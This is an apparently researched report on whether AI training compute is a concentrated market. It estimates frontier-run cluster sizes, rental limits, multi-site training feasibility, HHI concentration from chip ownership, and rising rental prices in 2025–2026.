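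Labs can compete fiercely with each other even if they all rent compute from one supplier, just as restaurants in a shopping centre compete for diners while renting from the same landlord. Rapid turnover among the best models therefore doesn't show that the market for training clusters is competitive. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, note a dramatic rise in the use of efficient open models but still call compute the most significant bottleneck.

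The turnover among the leading models counts against a more serious fear, that the big cloud companies decide which AI labs survive. If these companies were shutting out labs that threatened their own models, those models should have taken the lead and kept it. Instead, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, the model beat Google's Gemini on tests of expert knowledge and reasoning, even though Anthropic was renting computing power from Google at the time.

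This evidence has two weaknesses. A cheap, small model can count as the best at its price, so some of the eight developers may never have needed a frontier-scale cluster. Anthropic also had Google and Amazon as investors, and a new lab may not have comparable backers.

### When to intervene

Even Meyers and Bourreau expect some chokepoints, such as datasets that only one company holds and records of how a customer has used a service. In compute, they point to Nvidia's chips and to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most developers use to program them. They also worry about slow planning decisions and grid connections, which favour companies that already have data centres.

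They want authorities to watch closely and act on specific evidence, partly because they think compute is unlikely to "tip", or swing irreversibly to one or two firms. Social networks tip because each new user makes them more attractive to the next, but a cluster doesn't become more useful to a lab when other labs rent from the same owner. Tipping is less likely without this effect, but still possible, because size can bring other advantages, such as cheaper finance and priority access to scarce chips.

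*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (Minnesota Law Review, 2026) goes further in opposing intervention. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could, such as a town's water supply. The article argues that the AI industry isn't one, and that antimonopoly measures could raise prices and lower quality in the long run.

The OECD warns that acting early may discourage innovation, while acting late may leave authorities facing a concentrated market that they can no longer easily change. The danger of delay differs between parts of a cluster. Accelerators age within a few years, so a company has to keep buying new ones to stay ahead. A site with a large grid connection can remain valuable for decades, so a company that secures the best sites now may keep its advantage through many generations of chips.

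## Whether a frontier model can be trained on ordinary rented chips

Most companies that rent out accelerators have only small clusters. Whether they can supply a frontier lab depends on how large a frontier training run is and how far the lab can split it between sites.

### The size of a frontier run

The number of chips a training run needs depends on the total operations, each chip's rated speed, the share of that speed it achieves, and the length of the run. According to Epoch AI, the largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If it achieves 40% of that, because it spends time waiting for memory and other chips, it completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. A run of Grok 4's size would then need about 145,000 H100s to finish in that time.

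Training for 200 days would halve the number of chips needed, as would doing all the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the H100 is about twice as fast. But labs usually keep some sensitive steps at higher precision. They also can't extend a run indefinitely, because a rival that starts later with better chips and methods may finish first. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stop getting longer, it expects labs to use more chips or spread their runs over more clusters.

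OpenAI has since used a bigger cluster. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company trained Astra, released in September, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it OpenAI's first run of that size. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying the chips were from its Grace Blackwell generation.

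Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one GB200, a chip of that generation, as 2.53 H100s. Astra's cluster was therefore equivalent to about 253,000 H100s. Over 100 days at 40% of rated speed, it could do about 9 × 10^26 operations, or 1.7 times the estimate for Grok 4. The 100-day duration is an assumption, so the true total could easily be half or double that.

Training runs may soon be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run with five times Grok 4's training compute would need more than 720,000 H100s for 100 days. Huang says there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next, which would be equivalent to about a million H100s if they are of the same generation.

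### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the Colossus 2 site in Memphis at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, more than four times the size of Astra's cluster. But its owner, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), shares the site with Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that one training run doesn't necessarily occupy a whole data centre. It ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first by power in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 and 824 for OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas.

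Astra's training run may have needed nearly all of the Abilene site if it began early in 2026. Astra was probably trained there, since Epoch AI lists no other Stargate site in Texas with working chips by late May. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene held about 250,000 H100-equivalents from late December 2025 to March 2026, almost exactly the computing power of Astra's 100,000 GPUs. By late May it held about twice as many.

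The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Training compute has grown faster, partly because runs have become longer. If both trends continued, the largest runs would outgrow the largest single sites within about four years, and even the best-supplied labs would have to train across several sites.

The world has far more chips than one training run needs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that share at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of roughly 12 to 17 million. Astra's cluster would be about 2% of that total. The hard part for a lab is getting that many chips in one place, on one network, at the same time.

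### What a customer can rent

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes unusually clear limits on renting chips. Its *Capacity Blocks for ML* describes a service for booking GPUs up to eight weeks ahead. A customer can reserve at most 64 machines in one block, and 256 across all its blocks on any date. AWS says the largest block has 512 GPUs, or 1,024 of its own Trainium chips, and the longest booking is six months. It places the machines in a block close together on a fast network, but separate blocks may be further apart. When AWS (2026) extended the service to its regions for government customers in June, it recommended Capacity Blocks for short pre-training jobs, fine-tuning, prototypes and surges in inference.

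Google's short bookings are even less suitable for a 100-day run. Google Cloud lets customers reserve TPUs for one to 90 days, according to its *Request a future reservation for up to 90 days (in calendar mode)*. Among the neoclouds, Lambda lists self-service clusters of 16 to more than 2,000 GPUs, although SemiAnalysis found that customers have to wait for approval. For more than 4,000 GPUs, Lambda offers single-tenant private clusters. A 2025 version of its site advertised private clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips on contracts of at least three years.

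In spring 2026, customers struggled to get even a tiny fraction of these amounts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a search for 64 H100s or H200s in which half the providers had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some tenants were dividing up their clusters and subletting them.

SemiAnalysis separates this trade from the offtake contracts that AI labs sign for four or five years. Those contracts typically cover 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, though some are larger. The table compares these sizes with the two runs, counting every chip as 2.53 H100s and assuming 40% of rated speed. It leaves out the limits on how long a customer can keep a block.

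| What the customer rents | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Time for a run like Grok 4 | Time for a run like Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single short-term block at AWS | 512 | 1,300 | 31 years | 54 years |
| All the short-term blocks one customer may hold there | 2,048 | 5,200 | 8 years | 13 years |
| 50-megawatt offtake contract | 24,000 | 61,000 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 100-megawatt offtake contract | 48,000 | 121,000 | 4 months | 7 months |
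| Astra's cluster | 100,000 | 253,000 | 2 months | 100 days |

Short-term rental clearly cannot supply a frontier run on one site, but it is still useful for serious work. In six months, 512 GPUs of this speed could do about 8 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, took just under 10^25.

Labs can and do rent enough chips for frontier training through offtake contracts, but they have to commit long in advance. A lab with one 100-megawatt contract could repeat the Grok 4 run in about four months, and the largest neocloud contracts, at about 100,000 GPUs, could match Astra's cluster. If Astra trained at Abilene, it ran on rented chips, because Oracle owns the computers there.

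Labs also need many chips outside the main cluster. Epoch AI found that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A lab can run many small experiments on separate groups of machines. SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs have been signing shorter contracts to supplement their big clusters, which leaves fewer ordinary rented chips for everyone else.

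### Why the chips have to keep exchanging updates

Joining many small blocks of chips would change this picture if it worked. Chips that train copies of a model on different text keep the copies identical by pooling their changes before every update. If two sites skipped this step, their copies would diverge. After 100,000 steps the lab would have two models, each trained on half the data, and averaging their parameters might produce a model worse than either.

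An ordinary internet connection is too slow for conventional training. Sending the 200 gigabytes of changes for a model with 100 billion parameters takes 27 minutes at one gigabit a second. If the computing for each step takes ten seconds, the chips will be idle more than 99% of the time.

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for distributed low-communication training. It works in rounds:

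1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains alone on its own text for several hundred steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives a single summary of everything it changed.
4. The sites average these summaries and apply the result to the shared starting copy. They also carry over some of the direction of earlier rounds, which steadies the process.
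5. Every site takes the updated model and begins again.

With eight sites, the method matched conventional training while communicating 500 times less, although the models had at most 400 million parameters. In the example above, 500 steps would take 5,000 seconds of computing followed by 1,600 seconds of sending, so the chips would now work about 76% of the time. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 16 would raise that to about 93%. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), by some of the same researchers, uses this kind of compression and also sends one part of the model at a time while training continues.

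The sites' models still drift further apart the longer they train alone, and adding more sites tends to make the averaged model worse. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) tested models of up to about 10 billion parameters and found that the penalty compared with conventional training shrank as models grew. That is encouraging, but a frontier model may have a hundred times as many parameters, and a small loss of quality matters more to a lab that is trying to have the best model.

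DiLoCo also requires every site to hold and train the whole model, so each site still needs many accelerators on a fast local network. With 200 ordinary blocks of 512 GPUs as the sites, each site would be barely big enough for a very large model, or too small.

### Runs that have used more than one site

Models well below frontier size can be trained over the public internet. Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents (*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). The chips spent about 96% of their time computing when all the machines were in the United States, and 83% when they were spread around the world.

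Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues went further in *Covenant-72B* (2026), training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens with volunteers who could join or leave during the run. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 5 × 10^23 operations. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as many. Some of that gap could plausibly close, since the number of chips people contribute has so far limited training as much as the method has. But nobody knows how the quality penalty would change with 1,000 times more computing.

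Large companies have found it easier to train across sites because they can connect them with private fibre. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes conventional training, with averaging at every step, across several data centres, using groups of 8,960 TPUs. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. Most of the remaining time was lost to faults and to rearranging the work around them, which also happens at a single site.

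The difference is bandwidth. A trillion-parameter model has about two terabytes of changes to exchange, which takes four and a half hours at one gigabit a second but 16 seconds at one terabit a second. A lab with links that fast could use DiLoCo with short rounds, or train without it.

So a frontier lab does not need all its chips in one cluster. Five 50-megawatt sites with 24,000 GB300s each would be worth more than Astra's cluster, and many more companies can supply a site of that size than one with 100,000 GPUs. The lab would have to find sites with enough fibre between them and get them all at about the same time. If the sites belonged to different companies, the lab would also have to make their hardware and software work together, and trust several operators with a copy of a model worth billions of dollars. Google avoided these problems because it ran every site itself.

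### Reinforcement learning needs less of one site

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pre-training, is easier to divide. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and a training step makes the successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference, so a lab can spread it over separate groups of machines.

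The traffic is also light. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, so 100,000 attempts take up four gigabytes. The main cluster must send its latest parameters to the other sites, but not after every step, because attempts from a slightly older version of the model are still useful. Prime Intellect demonstrated this in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model with attempts generated on machines around the world.

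If 40% of the computing for a run like Astra goes into generating attempts, and the lab moves all of it elsewhere, the main cluster shrinks from 253,000 H100-equivalents to about 152,000. The run would still be out of reach for a company with 2,000 GPUs to rent. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. That supervision is also inference, so it could in principle happen at another site.

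Not every spare GPU can do this work. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, while a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. SemiAnalysis notes that the largest models run best on Nvidia's newest racks, which link 72 chips closely together. Those racks are also in short supply. A lab that moves its inference elsewhere can choose from more suppliers, but it bids against other companies that need chips to run chatbots.

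### What would happen if the price rose

Competition authorities usually define a market with the hypothetical monopolist test. They ask whether one firm that owned everything in the proposed market could profitably raise the price by 5% to 10%. If not, they add the next-best substitute and repeat the test.

How many sales the firm can lose before a price rise becomes unprofitable depends on its profit margin. Suppose it rents out GPUs for $2.00 an hour and spends $0.60 of that on power and upkeep, leaving $1.40. If it raises the price by 10%, it makes $1.60 an hour. If it used to sell 100 hours, it now earns more only if it still sells over 87.5. Cluster owners have high margins like this because they have already paid for the chips, so losing just one-eighth of their sales would cancel the gain.

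During a shortage, the test makes even a small provider look like a monopolist, because it can raise its price by 10%, lose a fifth of its customers and replace them from the queue the next day. The test makes more sense when it starts from a price at which the queue has gone and a further rise would leave chips idle. Economists call the opposite error the cellophane fallacy, after an American case about food wrapping. If a monopolist has already raised its price as far as it can, its customers are about to switch to poor substitutes, so the market looks wider than it is.

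A fine-tuning job, which adapts an existing model with a modest amount of data, might take 64 GPUs for a week. If one firm owned all the short-term blocks at Amazon, Google and Microsoft and charged 10% more, many customers would go to a neocloud or use their own servers. Tenants with spare machines could also undercut the firm by subletting them. The market for this kind of job is broad, and the count of more than 100 providers describes it fairly in normal times.

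A mid-sized run of 10^25 operations needs about 2,900 H100s or 1,150 GB200s for 100 days. That is close to the largest cluster a developer can rent without a private contract, and similar to the one DeepSeek used for V3. Dozens of companies could supply a cluster of this size. If prices rose, a developer could also join two or three smaller clusters with a method like DiLoCo, since *Covenant-72B* used far smaller groups of machines for a run about a twentieth of the size. The market is narrower than for fine-tuning, but a firm that owned only the hyperscalers' share would probably still lose too many customers if it raised prices. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 11,400 GB200s, so the developer would have to use the private clusters that providers sell on long contracts.

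Frontier runs are the difficult case. One proposed market consists of rented clusters with at least 100,000 recent GPUs on one site. At $2.00 per H100-equivalent hour, a run like Astra costs about $1.2 billion, so a 10% price rise would add $120 million. The lab could avoid the increase by training on a 100-megawatt cluster for seven months, but its model would come out more than three months late, and the best models typically keep their lead for only a few months. Most labs would pay the increase. Renting thousands of small blocks instead wouldn't be an option, because they can't do the job at any price.

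Several medium-sized sites are a more realistic substitute. A lab that loses 7% of its computing time by splitting a run is about as well off as one that pays 7.5% more for a single site, and 7.5% is in the middle of the range the test uses. Google lost slightly under 7% in the Gemini run, and distance caused only some of that loss. So if a lab can get good fibre between its sites, the proposed market is probably too narrow and should include sites with tens of thousands of GPUs. CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, which Epoch AI estimated at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, would clearly belong in it.

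The market shouldn't include the small providers, however, even though they rent out the same chips. Suppliers negotiate large contracts individually and know who the customer is, so they can charge a frontier lab more than a start-up that wants 64 GPUs. A lab can't avoid the higher price by subletting from hundreds of start-ups. American and European authorities both accept that a group of customers can form a separate market when sellers can target them with higher prices.

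The remaining alternative is to build a cluster, if the lab has enough time. Renting a cluster the size of Astra's for five years would cost about $22 billion at $2.00 per chip per hour, so a 10% price rise would add $2.2 billion. To avoid that increase, a lab with enough capital would seriously consider buying its own chips, as xAI did. It could also invite offers from any company able to obtain the chips, power and buildings. A lab that needs to start training next month can do neither, and in spring 2026 it might have found no supplier at all.

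## How concentrated the ownership of AI chips is

Being able to spread a training run over several medium-sized sites does little to widen a lab's choice of suppliers if one or two companies own all the sites it could rent. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

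Epoch AI's original estimate was lower. It put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once as Oracle's and again under "other" owners, which added about a million H100-equivalents to the world total. Cutting a total of 21 million to 20 million raises the five companies' share from 68% to 71%, so the correction probably explains most of the difference between the two estimates.

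The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI hadn't finalised its data for the following quarter. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so large sites on Epoch AI's list, some of them still under construction, amounted to about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, more than twice the 20 million in the ownership figures, so most of the chips now in use may be newer than those figures.

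Hints from more recent data point both ways on whether ownership has become more concentrated. Nvidia said its five biggest customers brought in slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, a smaller share than before, and that other customers had led its growth. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. Google used to own every TPU, but Anthropic has now ordered some of its own, so not all of these shipments add to Google's share.

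### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

No public register records who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. It assigns all of Google's TPUs sold before 2026 to Google, and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon.

Ownership of Nvidia's chips is harder to estimate, because Nvidia reports how much its largest customers spend in total, but not how much each spends. Epoch AI splits the total using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It estimates that for most of 2025 Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Meta for about 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7% to 8%. It then raises their chip counts by 3% to 6%, because big buyers get discounts.

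Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips CoreWeave owns from the company's electrical capacity. CoreWeave said it had 850 megawatts running at the end of 2025. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, and the newer Blackwell chips need a little over 2. Including chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed, Epoch AI estimates a total of about 852,000 H100-equivalents. To check the method, it calculated that the installed chips should have earned CoreWeave about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion the company reported.

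Other estimates have been much further off. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its own figures. Each chip has about two-thirds the computing power of an H100, so the cut removed about 720,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 4% of the world total.

The unit of measurement also affects each owner's share. Epoch AI says that conversions based on 8-bit speed are most accurate for training, where raw computing speed is usually the limit. Inference depends more on memory. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as fast as its 8-bit computing power. An owner with mostly new chips therefore has a larger share of inference capacity than of H100-equivalents.

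### From shares to a concentration index

Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 20% adds 400 points, while 20 firms with 1% each add only 20 in total.

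Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). In round numbers, Microsoft had 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle 1 million. Out of 20 million, their shares are 25%, 17.5%, 12.5%, 11.25% and 5%, so together they contribute:

25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.25² + 5² ≈ 1,240

The other 29% belongs to owners that Epoch AI can only partly identify. CoreWeave has about 4.3%, xAI had 2.8% and Tesla had 0.6%, which together add 26 points. If thousands of small owners held the rest, they would add almost nothing, and the total would be about 1,265. Larger owners would add more, but Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so none of them should have more than 4.3%. If each had that much, the total would be about 1,355.

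Any error in that upper limit most likely comes from the estimates for China. Epoch AI counts Chinese buyers as one group with just over 5% of world compute, and separately estimates that smugglers brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Even if one firm owned every AI chip in China, including the highest estimate of smuggled chips, the index would rise only to about 1,470.

Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. They presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500 and classed markets below 1,500 as unconcentrated. Ownership of all AI chips is about as concentrated as a market with seven or eight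 equal firms. That is well below the 2023 threshold for high concentration, and the 2010 guidelines would have classed it as unconcentrated.

Errors in the data probably don't change that result, and they matter far less than the choice of which chips to count. The largest uncertain item is Google's TPUs, which plausibly amount to 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. At the ends of that range, the five companies contribute about 1,145 or 1,320, still well short of 1,800.

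### Taking out the chips nobody can rent

A lab looking for a supplier can't rent chips that their owners keep for their own use. Meta has no cloud division, and at the end of 2025 xAI and Tesla also kept their chips for themselves. Without these three companies, the total falls to about 17 million H100-equivalents, Google's share rises to 29%, and the HHI rises to between 1,550 and 1,675.

Google also keeps many of its chips for its own use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites a statement from Google that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. If only that half is counted, Microsoft is the largest owner, with 24%, and the HHI falls back to between 1,245 and 1,415. Excluding captive capacity can therefore make the market look more or less concentrated, depending on whose chips are excluded. Half is still too high for Google,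 because its cloud business also runs Gemini for business customers. Microsoft and Amazon use some of their chips for their own products too, but nobody outside the companies knows how many.

That calculation still treats all the unidentified owners as potential suppliers, but some are Chinese companies, businesses that use their own servers, or government-backed projects, which aren't. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. Suppose those 15 together own as much as CoreWeave, the most the estimate allows, and that labs can rent only from them, CoreWeave and the four big clouds. The HHI is then about 2,100, and Microsoft's share is 31%.

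| What counts | Total, in millions of H100-equivalents | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips | 20 | Google, 25% | 1,265–1,355 |
| Without Meta, xAI and Tesla | 17.1 | Google, 29% | 1,550–1,675 |
| Also without half of Google's chips | 14.6 | Microsoft, 24% | 1,245–1,415 |
| Only the four big clouds, CoreWeave and the next 15 neoclouds | 11.2 | Microsoft, 31% | About 2,100 |

Which competitors are counted could decide a merger case. If Microsoft bought CoreWeave, the HHI for all AI chips would rise by about 150 points but stay below 1,800, and the merged firm would have only 22% of the chips. The agencies could still object, but they would need other evidence. In the narrowest market in the table, the same purchase would raise the HHI by 475 points to nearly 2,600, and the agencies would presume harm.

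Owners of captive chips can also start renting them out. In spring 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A calculation at the end of 2025 that left out xAI because it served only itself would have missed a supplier about to offer one of the world's largest clusters. Meta could in principle do the same if rents rose far enough, but it would have to give up computing power it uses for its own models and advertising, and it has recently been renting extra capacity from others.

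### Counting only suppliers of the largest sites

The narrowest plausible market is the suppliers that can provide a site like the one OpenAI used for Astra, which had about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI have built sites at least that large. Google is a plausible fifth supplier because it owns more chips than any of them, but those chips are spread across many buildings, so the total doesn't prove that Google has a site that large to rent out.

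A market defined to include only five suppliers is highly concentrated under the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, whatever their relative sizes. The guidelines set the threshold at a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) above 1,800. The HHI is lowest when all firms are the same size, and five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000. The minimum is 1,667 for six firms and 1,000 for ten.

The minimum size of a site therefore matters a great deal. If several medium-sized sites can replace one giant one, as the Gemini 2.5 run suggests, the market also includes CoreWeave and perhaps a handful of other neoclouds. The index could then fall below 1,800, or stay above it if the largest suppliers still had most of the capacity. A supplier's share should be based on how much capacity it can offer on suitable networks rather than on all the chips it owns, and no one publishes the figures needed to calculate that.

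Ownership shares don't show how much capacity a new lab could rent. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The site counts toward Amazon's share, but a new lab can't rent any of it. A better measure for that lab would be each supplier's share of the large sites that are due to open in the next year or two and have no tenant yet.

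### What regulators have found

An investigation by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, completed in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, with Google a distant third. It concluded that competition wasn't working well, partly because of egress fees and technical obstacles to switching, and recommended that the authority consider using its newer powers over large digital firms against Amazon and Microsoft.

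Two shares of 30% are enough for an HHI of 1,800, and two of 40% give 3,200, so cloud infrastructure in Britain looks considerably more concentrated than the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon has about 12.5% of the world's AI chips and Microsoft 17.5%, roughly half their shares of British cloud spending or less. This compares one country with the whole world, but the gap is large. The British shares, like the worldwide cloud figures, also aren't specific to accelerators. The authority treated AI as something that might change competition between cloud companies, rather than as a separate market for training clusters.

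The European Commission opened three cloud investigations in November 2025, stressing the importance of the cloud to AI. Two concern whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" even though they may not meet the usual numerical thresholds of the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts extra duties on the largest digital platforms. The third concerns whether the law's rules suit cloud computing.

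The legal test doesn't fit training compute well, though. It defines a gatekeeper as an important gateway through which businesses reach their customers, as an app store is for software developers. A lab that rents a cluster to train a model isn't using it to reach customers. A cloud service could therefore qualify because thousands of businesses depend on it, even if every frontier lab had many other places to train. It could also fail the test while controlling the only cluster a lab could get. The British and European remedies may still help labs, for instance by making it easier to move data, but neither set of investigations has measured who controls frontier-scale compute.

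### Owning chips, using them and controlling them

Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI owns almost none, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind used similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, followed by Anthropic with 1.2 million, Meta's lab with 1 million and xAI with 0.6 million. The estimate for DeepMind is especially uncertain (1 million to 2.5 million) because Google doesn't publish how much of its compute the lab gets.

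Epoch AI concluded in May that these five labs probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. Its later estimates of the labs' compute add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the working total if chips take one quarter to install after the maker sells them, and 51% if they take two. The labs' share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be under half.

Use is much less concentrated than ownership. With the one-quarter delay, the five labs contribute about 325 points to an HHI based on use, compared with 1,240 for the five largest owners. This weakens the idea that the hyperscalers have kept most of the compute for their own frontier labs. OpenAI may have had more compute than any lab inside a hyperscaler, even though almost all of the compute it uses belongs to other companies.

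A lab that rents chips has them only until its contract ends, and the owner then chooses who gets them next. Google owns its chips, so it could move some from advertising to DeepMind next month. OpenAI can't get more chips from Oracle without another agreement, and if Oracle has promised its new capacity to another customer, OpenAI has to look elsewhere.

Several companies often share control of a cluster. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, the data-centre developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or partly own the buildings. Oracle buys the chips, and OpenAI trains on them. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so it counts Abilene's chips as Oracle's. That rule is sensible for tracking ownership, but OpenAI decides how to use the chips day to day, and none of the other three companies could give them to a rival lab while the contract runs.

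Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds, so it controls more chips than it owns and they control fewer. A neocloud that the data count as an independent competitor may therefore be adding to the largest firm's capacity. For example, if Microsoft had rented half of CoreWeave's chips at the end of 2025, counting those chips as Microsoft's would raise its share of the narrowest market in the table from 31% to 35%, and the HHI from about 2,100 to 2,300.

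### Why the labs' share may rise

OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Anthropic may be growing faster still. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. By contrast, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

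The two labs can grow faster than the industry because their revenue is rising so quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $17 billion in the third, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Revenue like that attracts investors and lets a lab outbid companies that use chips for less profitable work. The hyperscalers' capital spending has also been growing fast, by about 70% a year, but more slowly than the labs' revenue.

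Small differences in growth rates add up over several years. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% within five. Soon after that they would have all of it, and could keep quadrupling their compute only if chip production sped up.

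Even if a dozen independent companies owned large clusters, a smaller lab could find that OpenAI and Anthropic had already reserved nearly all of them. The obstacle would then be its rivals' long contracts, rather than a cloud company protecting its own models. The two big labs would also gain bargaining power over their suppliers, because a cluster owner that lost one of them might struggle to find another customer as large.

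Anthropic already spreads its orders widely. Of the $895 billion it has committed to spend, mostly on compute, about $161 billion is for equipment leases involving Broadcom, $121 billion is for Google, up to $120.5 billion is for SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion is for Amazon. No single company accounts for more than 18%. But Broadcom produces TPUs with Google, so if the leased equipment is mainly TPUs, as Anthropic's earlier orders from Broadcom were, Google is involved in nearly a third of the total. Anthropic also plans to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips on top of the $895 billion.

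The leases will also make ownership harder to measure. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The two labs together had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If an investment fund holds legal title to a TPU that Anthropic leases, Epoch AI could reasonably assign the chip to either the fund or Anthropic. Either way, the hyperscalers' share would fall, even though Google designed the chip and might be the only company able to supply its successor.

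## What rising prices and waiting lists show

In mid-2025, companies renting out accelerators were still competing for customers, but by the following spring they were choosing among them. SemiAnalysis, which tracks the rental market and also arranges some deals in it, reports that suppliers could now ask for larger prepayments, longer contracts and start dates that suited them. The number of suppliers had been growing, so a loss of competitors can't explain the change. Demand growing faster than supply can explain it, although a shortage can also make market power harder to detect.

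### List, spot and contract prices

Customers pay very different prices for the same chip, depending on how they rent it. A list price is the hourly rate a provider advertises for on-demand rental. Providers seldom change it, so when demand rises, their machines fill up first and the list price goes up later in a single jump. A spot price moves with demand and applies to spare machines, which the provider can usually take back at short notice. In early 2026, some AWS customers were paying a spot price of $14 an hour for a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

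A contract price is the price a buyer and seller privately agree on for a fixed block of chips over months or years. Contracts of six months or more make up most of the rental market, so these prices matter most, but outsiders rarely see them. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 market participants each month and publishes the middle half of the prices it finds for one-year H100 contracts. It also publishes a composite index that, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, averages prices from many sources and gives extra weight to hyperscalers.

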